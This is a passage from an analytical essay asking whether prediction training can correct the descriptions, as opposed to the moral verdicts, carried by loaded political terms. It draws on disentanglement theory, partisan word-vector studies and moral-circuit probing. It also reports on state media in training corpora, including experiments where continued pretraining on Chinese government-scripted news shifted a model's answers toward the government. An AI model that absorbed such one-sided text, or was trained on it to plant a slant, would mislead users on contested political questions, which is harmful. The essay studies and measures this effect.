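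A learner therefore predicts text better if it represents who is speaking. Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, demonstrated this with an artificial encyclopedia of 10,000 documents, each a list of ten statements by a single author. Some authors believed one set of statements, some believed another, and the rest believed both, even where the two sets contradicted each other. He trained a small neural network to predict the text without telling it who had written what. A simple classifier could then identify the type of author with 98% accuracy from the network's internal state at the fifth token. When he set the starting state to the average for the first type, the network produced that type's statements 89% of the time.

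Andreas also describes an earlier network that other researchers had trained on 82 million Amazon product reviews. A single unit in it predicted with 92% accuracy whether a review's rating was favourable, although the training data did not include the ratings. Reviews both describe and judge, as thick terms do, and reviewers disagree about the same products. Representing the reviewer's opinion of a product helped the network predict the text, and this did not require the network to have its own opinion.

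If the learner reads only the agency's text, it has nothing to gain from representing the source:

| Share of text from the agency | Loss if the learner ignores the source | Loss if it knows the source | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.693 | 0.325 | 0.368 |
| 80% | 0.573 | 0.325 | 0.248 |
| 99% | 0.342 | 0.325 | 0.017 |
| 100% | 0.325 | 0.325 | 0 |

The learner might have stored either "this writer condemns the group" or "this group is to be condemned". In text that mixes the agency's reports with the wire service's, these lead to different predictions, because the two writers use different labels for the same group. In the agency's text alone, they lead to the same prediction for every word, so the learner has no evidence that the condemnation is only one party's view. When 1% of the text comes from the wire service, it does have evidence, but using this evidence improves its predictions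 less than a twentieth as much as it would in an equal mix.

Training on mixed text doesn't make the learner neutral either. If 80% of its training text came from the agency, and it must predict a label with no clue about the source, its best prediction is to give "terrorist" a probability of 0.74, which reflects how much each side published.

Next-word training can also leave a false description in place. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small models from scratch on 5,000 mathematical problems, each appearing once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. He then measured the correct solution's share of the total probability a model assigned to it and to every wrong solution his method could have generated. A model that only reproduced the frequencies in its training text would give the correct solution a 50% share.

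When the wrong solutions all followed one consistent false rule, the models' preference for the correct solutions was between 43.5% and 48.8%, depending on model size. Krestnikov attributes the shortfall below 50% to the wrong solutions being slightly shorter. When the errors were random, his 86-million-parameter model's preference for the correct solutions was 59%, while smaller models favored neither kind. These are toy problems in a preprint by one researcher, and in a separate experiment one consistent false rule was slightly disfavored. But the result suggests that a model trained on official text might learn to discount an agency that misdescribes its opponents at random, while if the agency misdescribes them all in the same way, the model could predict its text well without learning that the description is false.

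### When the target is an event

*How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers trained language models on yes-or-no questions drawn from news events whose outcomes were already known. They rewarded each forecast with a proper scoring rule, under which forecasters do best on average by reporting the probability they actually believe. Log loss and the Brier score are both proper scoring rules. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) defines the Brier score as the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't.

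Suppose the invented agency calls 100 groups terrorist, and 60 of them attack civilians during the following year. This 60% doesn't conflict with the earlier figure of 90%, because the 90% was how often the agency uses the word for groups that attack civilians, while the 60% is how often the groups it calls terrorist go on to attack civilians.

A learner that almost fully trusts the agency might read the label as a 95% chance that a group attacks civilians. Its log loss is then 0.051 on each of the 60 groups that do and 2.996 on each of the 40 that don't, an average of 1.229. That is much worse than the 0.693 it would get by ignoring the label and always predicting 50%. Reading the label as a 60% chance lowers the average to 0.673, and no other single probability does better. The 60% reading also has a better Brier score, 0.240 compared with 0.363 for the 95% reading.

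Errors of this kind correct the learner's beliefs about what the label describes, but the correction depends on who decides what happened. If the agency's own reports settle the answer to "Will this group commit terrorism this year?", all 100 groups may count as a yes.

| How the learner reads the label | Average loss if independent observers settle the question | Average loss if the agency settles it |
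|---|---|---|
| 95% likely to mean attacks | 1.229 | 0.051 |
| 60% likely to mean attacks | 0.673 | 0.511 |

In the last column, the more accurate reading is penalized ten times as much as the credulous one. The learner is again predicting the agency's vocabulary, even though the question appears to be about events. Developers can reduce the problem by asking whether a group killed civilians and by checking several sources, although governments also dispute who is a civilian.

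Suppose next that one learner holds that all 100 groups deserve condemnation and another holds that none do. If both take the label to mean a 60% chance of attacks, both have an event loss of 0.673. If both expect the agency to write "terrorist" 90% of the time, they also have the same word loss. Neither calculation uses their views on condemnation. If the agency printed the sentence "all 100 groups deserve condemnation", a model that gave it a low probability would incur a loss. That loss would be the same whether the sentence was right or wrong.

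The training procedure adjusts each parameter according to how much a small change in it would alter the loss. If a parameter affected only a model's verdicts and none of the predictions that developers score, this adjustment would be zero. In real networks, however, the same parameters contribute to many outputs, so correcting something else may also shift a verdict. Developers also commonly shrink all parameters slightly during training, so a part of the model that never helps with prediction tends to fade. A verdict is therefore more likely to persist if it helps the model predict what people write, as the condemnation in the agency's text does.

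### How a corrected fact can reach a verdict

Prediction can still put pressure on a verdict indirectly, when the verdict rests on a description that prediction corrects. Someone might condemn a group by reasoning like this:

1. Groups that attack civilians deserve condemnation.
2. This group attacks civilians.
3. So this group deserves condemnation.

Events can show that the second premise is false, and in the invented example they do so for 40 groups. A reasoner who condemned those groups only because of the second premise no longer has a reason to condemn them. Some of them may still deserve condemnation for other reasons, such as kidnapping soldiers or running extortion rackets. The events don't affect the first premise or the condemnation of the other 60 groups.

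The correction can matter even before anyone knows which 40 groups the agency got wrong. Suppose the reasoner condemns a group only when it is at least 90% sure the group attacks civilians. The agency's label was enough when it made the reasoner 95% sure, but now that it makes the reasoner only 60% sure, the reasoner has to look at each group's record before condemning it.

This works only if the reasoner condemns groups for attacking civilians. Another reasoner might condemn any group the agency calls terrorist, using the label as what Dummett would have called the application rule. It could learn that 40 of the 100 groups have never attacked civilians, forecast their behaviour very well, and still recommend treating all 100 the same way.

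People respond to a corrected fact in both ways. In 1975 a British court convicted six men of bombing two pubs in Birmingham, where 21 people had died. The Court of Appeal quashed the convictions in 1991, and newspapers that had called the men terrorists began to call them victims of a miscarriage of justice, a change that didn't require anyone to think better of the bombing. In 2002 American officials deported Maher Arar, a Canadian engineer whom they suspected of links to al-Qaeda, to Syria, where he was tortured. A Canadian inquiry cleared him in 2006 and Canada apologised, but the United States kept him on its watch list, saying it had its own information. That may have been true, but an official who wanted to keep a verdict after losing the original ground for it would have said the same thing.

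Word prediction can reward a model for learning the link between a label and its evidence, to the extent that writers keep that link. If newspapers usually drop "terrorist" after an acquittal, a model will have a lower loss if it predicts that they will. If an official agency never drops the word, a model trained on the agency's text will have a lower loss if it predicts that the label will stay even when the evidence no longer supports it. Event prediction doesn't directly reward either habit, because a forecast of what a group will do is scored the same way whether or not the forecaster still condemns the group.

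### Verdicts that imply predictions

One could object that verdicts imply predictions. People who call a government illegitimate usually expect its citizens to resist it, and a minister who praises "stability" probably expects unrest to make everyone poorer. If these predictions turn out to be wrong, the verdicts seem less justified.

The result of a forecast should often change the verdict, but it helps to ask which part of the verdict the forecast tested. "Legitimate" can mean that most citizens accept a government's right to rule. Surveys and voting can test this, though less well where people are afraid to answer honestly. It can also mean that the government actually has that right. A forecaster who learned to predict obedience perfectly would know a great deal about legitimacy in the first sense, but could still think that the government had no right to that obedience.

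Prediction can do most to correct someone whose verdicts depend entirely on consequences. Suppose an official supports detaining petitioners because she believes it prevents deadly riots. If good forecasts show that detentions lead to more deaths than they prevent, then by her own standard she has to withdraw her support. The forecasts don't test that standard, which is that fewer deaths are better. A colleague who values obedience for its own sake could accept the same forecasts and keep detaining people.

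In political argument, people usually defend verdicts with claims about consequences, and many of those claims are wrong. A model that had learned to forecast accurately could drop much of what official language suggests about separatists causing wars or crackdowns preventing them. It might even change most of its practical advice. But prediction can't supply the standard that makes a forecast a reason for or against something.

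### Whether moral facts cause events

Some moral realists would reject the idea that a verdict can be wrong without affecting any event, because they think moral facts help to explain what happens. Railton (1986), in *Moral realism*, argued that facts about what is valuable or right may be part of the causal explanation for what people believe and do. On his account, roughly, a society that discounts a group's interests tends to produce discontent in that group, even if its members have not yet concluded that anyone is treating them unjustly.

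Historians sometimes write as if injustice itself affected events. *Moral Explanations* gives the example "The injustice of slavery contributed to its demise". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Additional Debates about Thick Concepts and Their Significance* gives one that uses a thick term, "People are starving because of the selfishness of others". If these explanations are true and injustice really is one of the causes, a learner that is wrong about injustice will make worse forecasts than one that is right about it. Prediction would then correct at least some verdicts directly.

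The best-known doubt about such explanations comes from Gilbert Harman. *Moral Explanations, Thick and Thin* (Cline, 2015) recounts that in 1977 he questioned whether moral properties explain anything. *The Moral Realism of Pragmatic Naturalism* (Rottschaefer, 2012) summarises his exchange with Nicholas Sturgeon, who held that moral facts help to explain people's moral judgements, while Harman held that facts about socialisation are enough. Harman's position is plausible for the invented agency. Its editors' training and instructions would predict quite well when they write "terrorist", and a learner that knew both would predict little better if it also knew whether the groups deserved the word.

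The claim that injustice causes revolt gives the realist a better case. But most realists accept that moral facts also supervene on non-moral ones, so moral facts would add nothing to the forecasts of a learner that had every non-moral fact about a society, including its wages, its prisons and who may vote. Real learners have much less information, so a single feature that summarised how badly a government treats people could lower their loss. A realist can say that this feature is injustice and that the learner has discovered a moral fact.

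It is hard to tell from the learner's forecasts whether it has got that fact right. Suppose it classifies ten governments as unjust and gives each an 80% chance of mass unrest within a year, but unrest occurs in only two. Its average loss is 1.332, and lowering its forecast to 20% would reduce the loss to 0.500. It could reach the lower forecast by reclassifying most of the governments as just, or by keeping them classified as unjust and lowering its estimate of how often injustice leads to unrest within a year. Railton himself allowed that repression, ignorance, or the weakness of the group that suffers can prevent discontent from showing. Both changes give the same loss, so choosing between them requires some way of recognising injustice other than by its effects.

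Even a learner with the right feature might not condemn anything. For example, the head of a secret police force has good reason to estimate accurately how badly the state treats people and how badly they think it treats them, but he may use these estimates to decide where to station his men.

Someone can also accept the historian's sentence about slavery without being a realist. Expressivists hold that moral judgements express attitudes and don't describe moral facts. In *Expressivist Explanations*, Sinclair (2012) argues that they can still treat moral explanations as perfectly good ones, by analogy with "the glass broke because it was fragile". Weak bonds between molecules physically caused the break, and calling the glass fragile means that it had some such weakness. If Sinclair is right, then even if using the word "unjust" improved a model's forecasts, that would not be evidence for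 realism.

So the realist objection succeeds in part. If something like Railton's theory is true, prediction can correct more than the narrowly descriptive part of a word, because it can correct the belief that a government treats its people justly. This correction works best for verdicts about institutions whose effects accumulate over years. It is much less clear what future event would depend on whether a dead gunman in Karachi deserved condemnation.

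### A theorem about hidden factors

So far, the learner in the example has stored its facts and verdicts separately, and the only question was which of them a loss could correct. A trained network might not store them separately. A theorem by Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, gives a reason to think that good predictions don't guarantee this separation.

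The theorem concerns data produced by hidden factors, as a photograph of a car is produced by the car's shape, its colour and the camera angle. A representation is disentangled if each factor has its own part of it, so that changing the colour alters only one part. Learning is unsupervised if the photographs come without labels for the factors. According to the theorem, unsupervised learning can't be relied on to find a disentangled representation without assumptions about both the model and the data.

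Two factors are enough to see why. Let *a* stand for how much a group attacks civilians and *v* for how strongly the author of a report condemns it. Suppose that both vary independently from report to report, each following the same standard bell curve, and that they determine the text of the report. Now define two new quantities:

- *s* = (*a* + *v*) / √2
- *t* = (*a* − *v*) / √2

This rotates a graph of *a* against *v* by 45 degrees. The cloud of points on that graph is round, so it looks the same after the rotation. This means *s* and *t* are also independent and follow the same bell curve. Anyone who knows *s* and *t* can recover *a* and *v*. Every report that could have come from *a* and *v* could therefore have come from *s* and *t* with the same probability.

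A model that stored *s* and *t* would predict the reports just as well as one that stored *a* and *v*. But if later training corrected *s* because the model had overestimated the attacks, the correction would also change the condemnation. That could make the verdict better or worse, depending only on how the model had mixed the two.

Locatello and colleagues prove that this isn't limited to bell curves. Any two or more independent factors whose distribution has a density can be remixed in infinitely many ways so that every new factor depends on every old one and the distribution stays the same. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020) emphasise in *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that more data doesn't help, because even infinitely many observations would fit the original and remixed factors equally well.

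They also trained more than 12,000 models on seven sets of images, using six methods designed to produce disentangled representations. The choice of method explained only 37% of the variation in how well the models separated the factors. Method and settings together explained 59%, and the rest was due to the random numbers at the start of training. They found no reliable way to tell, without labels, which models had separated the factors well.

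The theorem doesn't show that language models mix facts with verdicts, because real data have structure that a suitable model might exploit, as the researchers say. The theorem also isn't about what "terrorist" means, so it doesn't support McDowell's claim that the description and the verdict are inseparable. Two people could agree that the word has two separable parts but disagree about whether a given network stores them separately.

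The theorem's proof also does not cover official political text, because it assumes that the factors are independent. In official text they clearly are not, since an agency condemns most of the groups that it describes as attacking civilians. Locatello and colleagues nevertheless expected a similar result for dependent factors.

*On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data* (Träuble, Creager and colleagues, 2020) studied what models learn when the factors behind their data are correlated. One example is foot length and body height, which people can imagine varying separately although tall people usually have big feet. If a model assumes independent factors but the real ones are correlated, it can fit the data perfectly only by mixing them. A model that kept the factors separate would fit less well, because it would give some probability to combinations that hardly ever occur,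 such as very tall people with tiny feet. In 4,260 trained models, the correlations showed up in the representations. A small number of labels after training could undo much of the mixing.

Language models don't assume independent factors in this way, so they don't necessarily have the same bias. But *Disentanglement and Generalization Under Correlation Shifts* (2021) shows that even with full labels, a model can't store correlated factors in statistically independent parts. It proposes requiring only that the parts be independent once the factors are known.

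### What would make separation possible

Some later results are more encouraging, and their assumptions indicate what kind of text would help. *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer, 2026) proves that a learner can recover the factors without labels, even when they are correlated, if two main conditions hold. Each factor has to change the data in a distinct way, and every combination of factors has to be possible. For instance, altitude and temperature are correlated, but a heated room on a mountain shows that they are separate factors.

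For the second condition to hold for attacks and condemnation, the text must contain all four combinations:

| | The author condemns the group | The author doesn't condemn it |
|---|---|---|
| **The group attacks civilians** | Common in the agency's text | Rare or absent in the agency's text |
| **The group doesn't attack civilians** | The agency's 40 mistaken labels | Groups that the agency has no quarrel with |

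The agency's text may contain no examples for the top right cell. It may also appear to contain none for the bottom left, because the agency describes those 40 groups as attackers too. Other writers' texts could supply examples for both. Ben Hecht's advertisement praising the "Terrorists of Palestine" belongs in the top right, at least for attacks that killed civilians, and so do the publications of most armed groups.

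The first condition is more plausible for a whole article than for a single thick term. A change in either the facts or the author's attitude can turn "militant" into "terrorist", whereas in an article, casualty figures follow the facts and words such as "martyred" follow the attitude. The proof is for quantities that vary smoothly, so it doesn't apply directly to words. In an accompanying experiment, Simon and colleagues trained 720 models on artificial data, some with the first condition built in and some without. All of them fitted the data about equally well, but the ones without the condition consistently failed to recover the factors.

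Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025) study next-word prediction in *I Predict Therefore I Am*. They assume that text comes from hidden concepts with distinct values, such as a topic or a tone, and that a passage almost determines which values produced it. Under these and some more technical assumptions, they show that a model's internal state is approximately a linear transformation of the logarithms of the concepts' probabilities given the text so far. Each number in that state may therefore be a weighted sum of information about several concepts, but someone with labelled examples can find the weights that extract any one of them.

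This result is compatible with the theorem, since *s* and *t* were also weighted sums of *a* and *v*. It suggests that a model trained on varied text will contain usable information about both what happened and who condemned it, even if it represents neither separately. With the agency's text alone, the assumption that a passage determines the concepts looks doubtful, because nothing in a report shows whether the agency used "terrorist" because of what the group did or because of what the agency thinks of it. The concept the model recovers is at best the author's condemnation, because whether the group deserved it was not one of the factors that produced the text.

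A related result limits what anyone can infer from the agency's behaviour. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) argues that observing what people do isn't enough to work out what they want if they may be irrational, and that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem. *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (2022) explains that a person's goals and way of making decisions together contain more information than their behaviour does, so different combinations can produce the same behaviour. Inferring people's goals from their choices therefore requires an assumption about how rational they are.

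The invented agency's 40 mistaken labels could have either of two causes. Its editors may condemn only groups that attack civilians but have poor information about which groups do. Or they may know exactly who attacks whom and condemn anyone who opposes the state. Both kinds of newsroom could publish the same 100 labels in the same words, and a model trained on either would have the same loss. But if somebody gave them proof that a group they had condemned had never harmed a civilian, only the first would print a correction.

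## What models learn from one-sided and many-sided text

A correction would show which kind of newsroom the invented agency has, but a model in training sees only what the agency published. Researchers who want to separate descriptions from verdicts in a model therefore usually add information of their own, such as a label for who was speaking. Webson, Chen and colleagues (2020) did this for American party politics in *Are "Undocumented Workers" the Same as "Illegal Aliens"?*

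### Splitting a phrase into two vectors

Webson and colleagues used word vectors, an older technique that gives each word one fixed list of numbers, with similar lists for words that appear in similar contexts. In vectors trained on partisan news, the phrases nearest to "government-run healthcare" and "economic stimulus" were grouped as much by party as by policy. The researchers wanted to replace each vector with two, one for the phrase's denotation, meaning what it refers to, and one for its connotation, which they simplified to the party that tends to use it.

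Their main source was speeches in the US Congress from 1981 to 2011. Each sentence had the speaker's party as a label. In two versions of the experiment it also had a label for the bill under debate (one of 1,029) or for that bill's policy topic (one of 41). The training worked like this:

1. One network turned each original vector into a denotation vector, and another turned it into a connotation vector.
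2. Classifiers tried to predict the bill and the party from each new vector.
3. The denotation network had a low loss if its vectors revealed the bill but left the party classifier guessing. The connotation network had a low loss in the opposite case.
4. A further network tried to rebuild the original vector from the two new ones, so that training would not discard everything except what predicted the labels.

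Researchers call this training adversarial because the party classifier learns to detect party while the denotation network learns to remove what the classifier detects. The penalty depends on how far the classifier's prediction is from an even split, where the distance is zero. If the classifier gives one party a probability of 0.9, the distance is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5), or 0.368. In the example of the state agency and the wire service, a learner gained the same amount by knowing its source. Webson and colleagues were therefore removing information that next-word training rewards a model for keeping.

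If the method works, "undocumented workers" and "illegal aliens" should become more similar in denotation and less similar in connotation. The researchers measured similarity on a scale from 1 (the vectors point the same way) to −1 (they point in opposite directions).

| Labels | Original similarity | Change in denotation | Change in connotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bill and party | 0.81 | +0.03 | −0.01 |
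| Policy topic and party | 0.81 | −0.09 | +0.14 |
| Party only | 0.95 | +0.03 | −1.28 |
| Publisher's political leaning only (news articles) | 0.96 | +0.01 | −0.20 |

Three of the four versions moved the pair in the right directions, though the change in connotation was tiny with bill labels. The fourth, which used topic labels, moved the pair the wrong way in both denotation and connotation. The results were clearer for "estate tax" and "death tax", two names for one tax. With bill labels, their similarity rose by 0.05 in denotation and fell by 0.76 in connotation.

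The test assumes that the two phrases in each pair refer to the same thing, which is doubtful for some pairs. "Illegal aliens" includes children, whom "undocumented workers" mostly leaves out. The list also pairs "waterboarding" with "interrogation", although most interrogations don't involve waterboarding. A method that gave those two the same denotation would remove a description, as a euphemism does.

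Every version needed labels for the speaker's party or the publisher's leaning. Two versions needed no labels for the bill or topic because they assumed that whatever the political label didn't explain was denotation. A party label shows who uses a phrase, which isn't quite the same as showing whether they are condemning anyone. With reports on the attack in Karachi, a researcher could use the event as one label and the news outlet as the other. With one ministry's statements, the second label would always be the same, so the classifier would have nothing to learn.

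It is also hard to tell when the political information is gone. When Webson and colleagues trained with a one-layer classifier, that classifier soon failed to find the information, but a four-layer classifier could detect it in the new vectors as well as in the original, unsplit ones.

Removing the partisan signal from the vectors seems to have damaged their descriptive meaning too. In a search engine, the original vectors drew 57% of results for right-leaning queries from right-leaning outlets, and the denotation vectors brought the political balance close to even. But in a sample of ten queries, the share of relevant documents among the top ten results fell from 78% to 37%. The researchers used the version without denotation labels for this test and thought that such labels might have helped.

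### What a "moral" component responds to

Newer models represent a word differently in each context, so researchers now look for the components that produce a judgement. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* tests what such components respond to. A component that changes how a model completes "Stealing medicine for a dying child is morally" might be responding to the moral subject, to any request for a judgement, or to the word "morally".

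To tell these apart, the researchers wrote pairs of short phrases that differ by a few words, such as comforting or mocking a crying child. Other pairs concerned etiquette (greeting or avoiding the host at a party), prudence, taste or evidence, and some described things without judging anyone's conduct. Five annotators rated the pairs without knowing the intended categories, and the researchers used their ratings to choose which 227 pairs to keep. They tested the models on every pair both with and without the word "morally".

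The researchers then ran a model on the worse phrase of a pair while copying in the output of one attention head from its run on the better phrase. The more this changed the answer, the more that head contributed to the judgement. In each model they tested ten heads that an earlier search had identified as moral. These heads contributed the same share to moral judgements as to the other judgements of conduct when "morally" was present (a ratio of 1.00), and nearly the same when it was absent (0.90), so they weren't specific to morality. Without the word, they contributed just as much when something good or bad happened to a person and nobody was to blame.

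The study also examined features, which are recurring patterns that a separate program extracts from a model's internal activity. These mostly responded to the word "morally". In one small Llama model, 91 features had seemed to distinguish moral prompts from neutral ones, with an average activity of 0.150 on moral prompts and 0.001 on neutral ones. When the researchers changed the last word of the moral prompts from "morally" to "typically", the activity fell to 0.007. When they added "morally" to the neutral prompts, it rose to 0.096.

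A researcher looking for condemnation of terrorists in a model could easily make the same mistake. A feature that is active for Ur Rehman's report but not for Latif's may respond only to the noun. To check, the researcher would have to swap "terrorists" and "militants" in descriptions of the same attack, then keep the noun and change the attack.

The results on heads are some evidence that models represent evaluation partly apart from its subject. In all 14 models, a single adjustment to the internal state shifted judgements about morals, manners and things. The models could still identify which standard was at issue. When asked what a pair was a matter of, each model gave the annotators' answer the highest probability 81% to 92% of the time. This makes it plausible that a verdict could change while the description stays the same. But the pairs are about everyday conduct, and finding the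 components required hand-made contrasts that people had checked, which are another kind of label.

Post-training did little to rearrange these components. In each model, the heads' relative contributions before and after post-training correlated at 0.87 to 0.97. Next-word prediction therefore seems enough to produce components for evaluating things, whether or not the evaluations are good.

### How much of the text comes from governments

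A model can learn that a verdict is one party's view only if its training text also includes other parties' views. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, found 118 million state media articles in 114 languages in FineWeb, a public collection of web pages for training language models. They divided the outlets into independent ones, such as the BBC, and controlled ones, such as Russia's RT, using a database that rates each outlet's funding, ownership and editorial control.

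State media make up only about 0.2% to 0.6% of the English web pages in each crawl, but controlled outlets' share of those state media pages rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. The share first jumped in 2016, when the number of pages from controlled outlets more than doubled. It jumped again after mid-2024 because independent outlets blocked the programs that collect web pages. Their page counts fell several-fold, while those of controlled outlets changed far less. Li and colleagues applied 2025 ratings of the outlets to every year. With the 2022 ratings, the share rises from 33% to 82%.

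In smaller languages, a few governments can supply a noticeable part of everything a model reads:

| Language | State media's share of all pages | Controlled outlets' share of those |
|---|---|---|
| Uyghur | 17.8% | 58.5% |
| Turkmen | 8.3% | 62.8% |
| Belarusian | 7.8% | 59.9% |
| Norwegian Nynorsk | 7.7% | 0% |
| Hausa | 7.0% | 2.7% |
| Khmer | 6.8% | 85.1% |
| Russian | 1.0% | 94.0% |
| Chinese | 0.2% | 74.8% |

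The Uyghur figure is a share of only about 166,000 pages. State media account for roughly 30,000 of them, many from outlets that the database hasn't rated. The 2025 ratings also class the US Agency for Global Media as "controlled", so the label doesn't always mean controlled by Beijing. One of the agency's broadcasters, Radio Free Asia, spent years reporting in Uyghur on China's detention camps. Text from two governments hostile to each other could teach a model more about who condemns whom than text from one independent broadcaster.

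Counting pages by web address also misses official text that other sites have copied. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) instead searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, another public training collection, for documents that shared long sequences of words with official text. For comparison, they used about 530,000 Chinese newspaper articles that they could trace to government scripts and about 199,000 more from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought.

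They found 3.1 million such documents, or 1.64% of the total, about 41 times the number from Chinese Wikipedia. Only 12% of the matches were on known government or news sites. Those matches make up about 0.2% of the total, the same as Li and colleagues' figure for Chinese. The agreement may be a coincidence, since the two teams used different collections and definitions, but it suggests that filtering out state media by web address would miss most of its wording. Among documents that mentioned political leaders and institutions, the share that matched ranged from about 3% to 24%.

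Officials repeat set phrases so consistently that the wording can identify them even after copying removes the byline. Commercial models had evidently learned some of these phrases. When Waight and colleagues gave several models the first ten words of a typical official phrase, the models completed the next ten correctly in 3% to almost 10% of cases. When the team later repeated the test, newer models completed the phrases substantially more often.

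### "Rejoined" and "annexed"

Li and colleagues also compared what Russian and Ukrainian state media wrote about Crimea. They used language models to extract statements of fact from the articles, reworded to make sense on their own. One Russian statement was that "the Crimea peninsula rejoined Russia", while a Ukrainian one was that "Russia annexed Ukraine's Crimea peninsula".

The two statements agree that Russia took over Crimea. "Rejoined" adds the earlier union, as "reunification" does, and suggests that Crimea did the joining. "Annexed" presents Russia as the one that acted and implies, correctly, that Ukraine didn't consent. Each verb also conveys a verdict, which a procedure meant to extract facts didn't remove.

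The two sides also chose different facts. Li and colleagues had a language model compare the statements without telling it which country each came from. On the referendum of March 2014, the Russian statements gave turnout, procedure and a vote of 96% to 97% for "reunification". The Ukrainian statements described an illegitimate annexation under pressure from Russia's military. A model could learn the announced result from the Russian statements and the presence of troops in the streets from the Ukrainian ones, and it would need both to judge how much weight to give the vote.

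The two governments' English output is very unequal. The researchers had 215,984 English articles from Russian state media and 4,066 from Ukrainian state media, so the mix was 98% Russian. By the calculation in the two-source example, a learner trained only on this text would gain 0.034 by identifying the source, less than a tenth of the gain from an even mix. English-language models are also trained on much other text about Crimea, so the imbalance matters more for a system that searches mainly official sources.

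Identifying the source would be fairly easy for a learner that attempted it. The researchers had a program choose yes-or-no questions to best distinguish Russian articles about Crimea from Ukrainian ones. For 93.9% of the sampled articles, its questions included whether the article described Crimea as part of Russia.

### Reading one claimant or all of them

Many chatbots search for documents before they answer and add what they find to the user's question. This method, called retrieval-augmented generation, changes a model's input but not its parameters. Li and colleagues used it to study how one-sided and many-sided documents affect answers about 251 disputed territories. They asked four models which country each territory belongs to, in English and in the languages of the countries that claim it.

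In the one-sided setting, models read only Russian state media when asked in Russian and only Ukrainian state media when asked in Ukrainian. In the many-sided setting, they read from a pool of all the claimants' media. For every model and type of source, the pool made answers more consistent across languages and reduced the gap between the controlling country's language and the other claimants' languages.

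The one-sided setting had its strongest effect with English articles aimed at foreigners, where two of the models showed a gap of more than 100% on the researchers' measure. This could be because governments write more combatively for foreign readers, or because models more readily adopt what they read in English. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

More consistent answers weren't more accurate, which the researchers measured by agreement with Wikipedia. State media text lowered agreement in eight of 16 comparisons and raised it in two. Agreement was lowest with the many-sided pool. Li and colleagues suggest that the competing arguments drew models away from Wikipedia's answer. That is plausible, since a pool of claims from interested governments may contain nothing that shows which of them is right.

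Wikipedia is a debatable standard here, though. Xia and Gomez-Zara (2026), in *Framing War Across Languages*, compared how 20 language editions portray the sides in 158 wars. The editions differed systematically when their own language community had fought in the war, but were very similar when it hadn't. This gives some support for using Wikipedia to score English answers about the Kuril Islands, but less for answers about the Falklands, where Britain fought. Even when editions from uninvolved language communities agree, they could still be wrong.

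The question also mixes a fact with a verdict, because "belongs to" can mean either that a country governs the territory or that it has the right to. If a model's answer changes from Ukraine to Russia after it is given Russian articles about Crimea, the model may now favor Russia's claim, or it may be treating the question as one about control. The experiment shows that answers changed, but finding out which of these happened would require asking about control and rights separately.

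The four models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Command-R and Llama 3.1 8B, all of them old by the time the study appeared. Li and colleagues chose them for comparison with earlier work and left newer models to later studies.

### Two Chinese encyclopedias

Retrieval doesn't change a model's parameters, so studying it can't show how training on one-sided text affects a model. In an early comparison of training texts in 2021, Eddie Yang and Margaret Roberts used word vectors trained on Baidu Baike, an online encyclopedia that operates under Chinese censorship, and others trained on the Chinese edition of Wikipedia, which China blocks. They compared how close political words were to favourable and unfavourable adjectives in each set.

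The two sets of vectors differed markedly on democracy, freedom and collective action, and on people and events in Chinese history. "Democracy" was closer to "stability" in the Wikipedia vectors and closer to "chaos" in the Baidu Baike vectors. When Yang and Roberts used the vectors to build programs that rated news headlines as positive or negative, the Baidu version tended to rate headlines about democracy and elections less favourably than the Wikipedia version did.

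Word vectors can't show that the verdicts had moved and the facts hadn't. An encyclopedia could bring the vectors for "democracy" and "chaos" close together by calling democracies bad, or by accurately reporting every riot in a democracy and leaving out the peaceful elections. Both methods can produce the same distances between words, so the distances don't reveal which one the encyclopedia used. Better forecasts could correct the impression that riots are typical of democracies, but not the judgement that democracies are bad.

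Chinese Wikipedia isn't neutral either. Its writers are mostly outside mainland China or willing to get around the block, so their views of democracy may also be unusual. Still, the vectors show that a program can learn noticeably different evaluations from two reference works in the same language that cover much the same subjects.

### Further training on scripted news

Waight and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of official wording. They continued pretraining Llama 2 13B, an open-weight model trained on relatively little Chinese text, on one of three sets of Chinese documents. The first was news that the government had scripted. The second was other news from state-controlled outlets, matched to the first by topic and date. The third was a random sample of Chinese web pages containing neither kind of news. After each run, they gave the model ordinary post-training in English,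 asked it 144 questions about China, and compared its answers with the original model's.

All three sets made the answers in Chinese more favourable to China's government, so some of the change came from training on more Chinese text. Scripted news had the largest effect. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the new model gave the more favourable answer almost 80% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if nothing had changed. The effect also appeared in other languages, most strongly in Japanese and in Chinese written in traditional characters, which share many characters with the training text.

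The matched news is the most useful comparison for the question of facts and verdicts. The scripts and the matched news covered the same subjects on the same dates, so the choice of events can't explain the scripts' extra effect. That effect may come from their praise, set phrases or repetition. But the scripts may also include different details of the same events, so the comparison doesn't rule out a difference in facts.

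One of the questions was whether China is an autocracy. Waight and colleagues print an answer from each model, with 64,000 documents of further training where there was any:

| Further training | Answer, in brief |
|---|---|
| None | Yes; power is concentrated in the central government |
| General Chinese web pages | Yes; the Communist Party leads the government |
| State-controlled news, not scripted | No; it has a hybrid system that separates party and government |
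| Scripted news | No; its socialist system is a form of democracy |

The two "no" answers may be wrong in different ways. One says that the party and government are separate. Readers can check this claim, and it is hard to defend when Xi Jinping leads both and the party's constitution says that the party leads everything. The other answer, from the model trained on scripted news, uses the government's own criteria for "democracy", which is a persuasive definition in Stevenson's sense, but it doesn't deny any particular fact about who holds power. These are single examples, so they show two ways an answer can become more favourable, but not which is more common.

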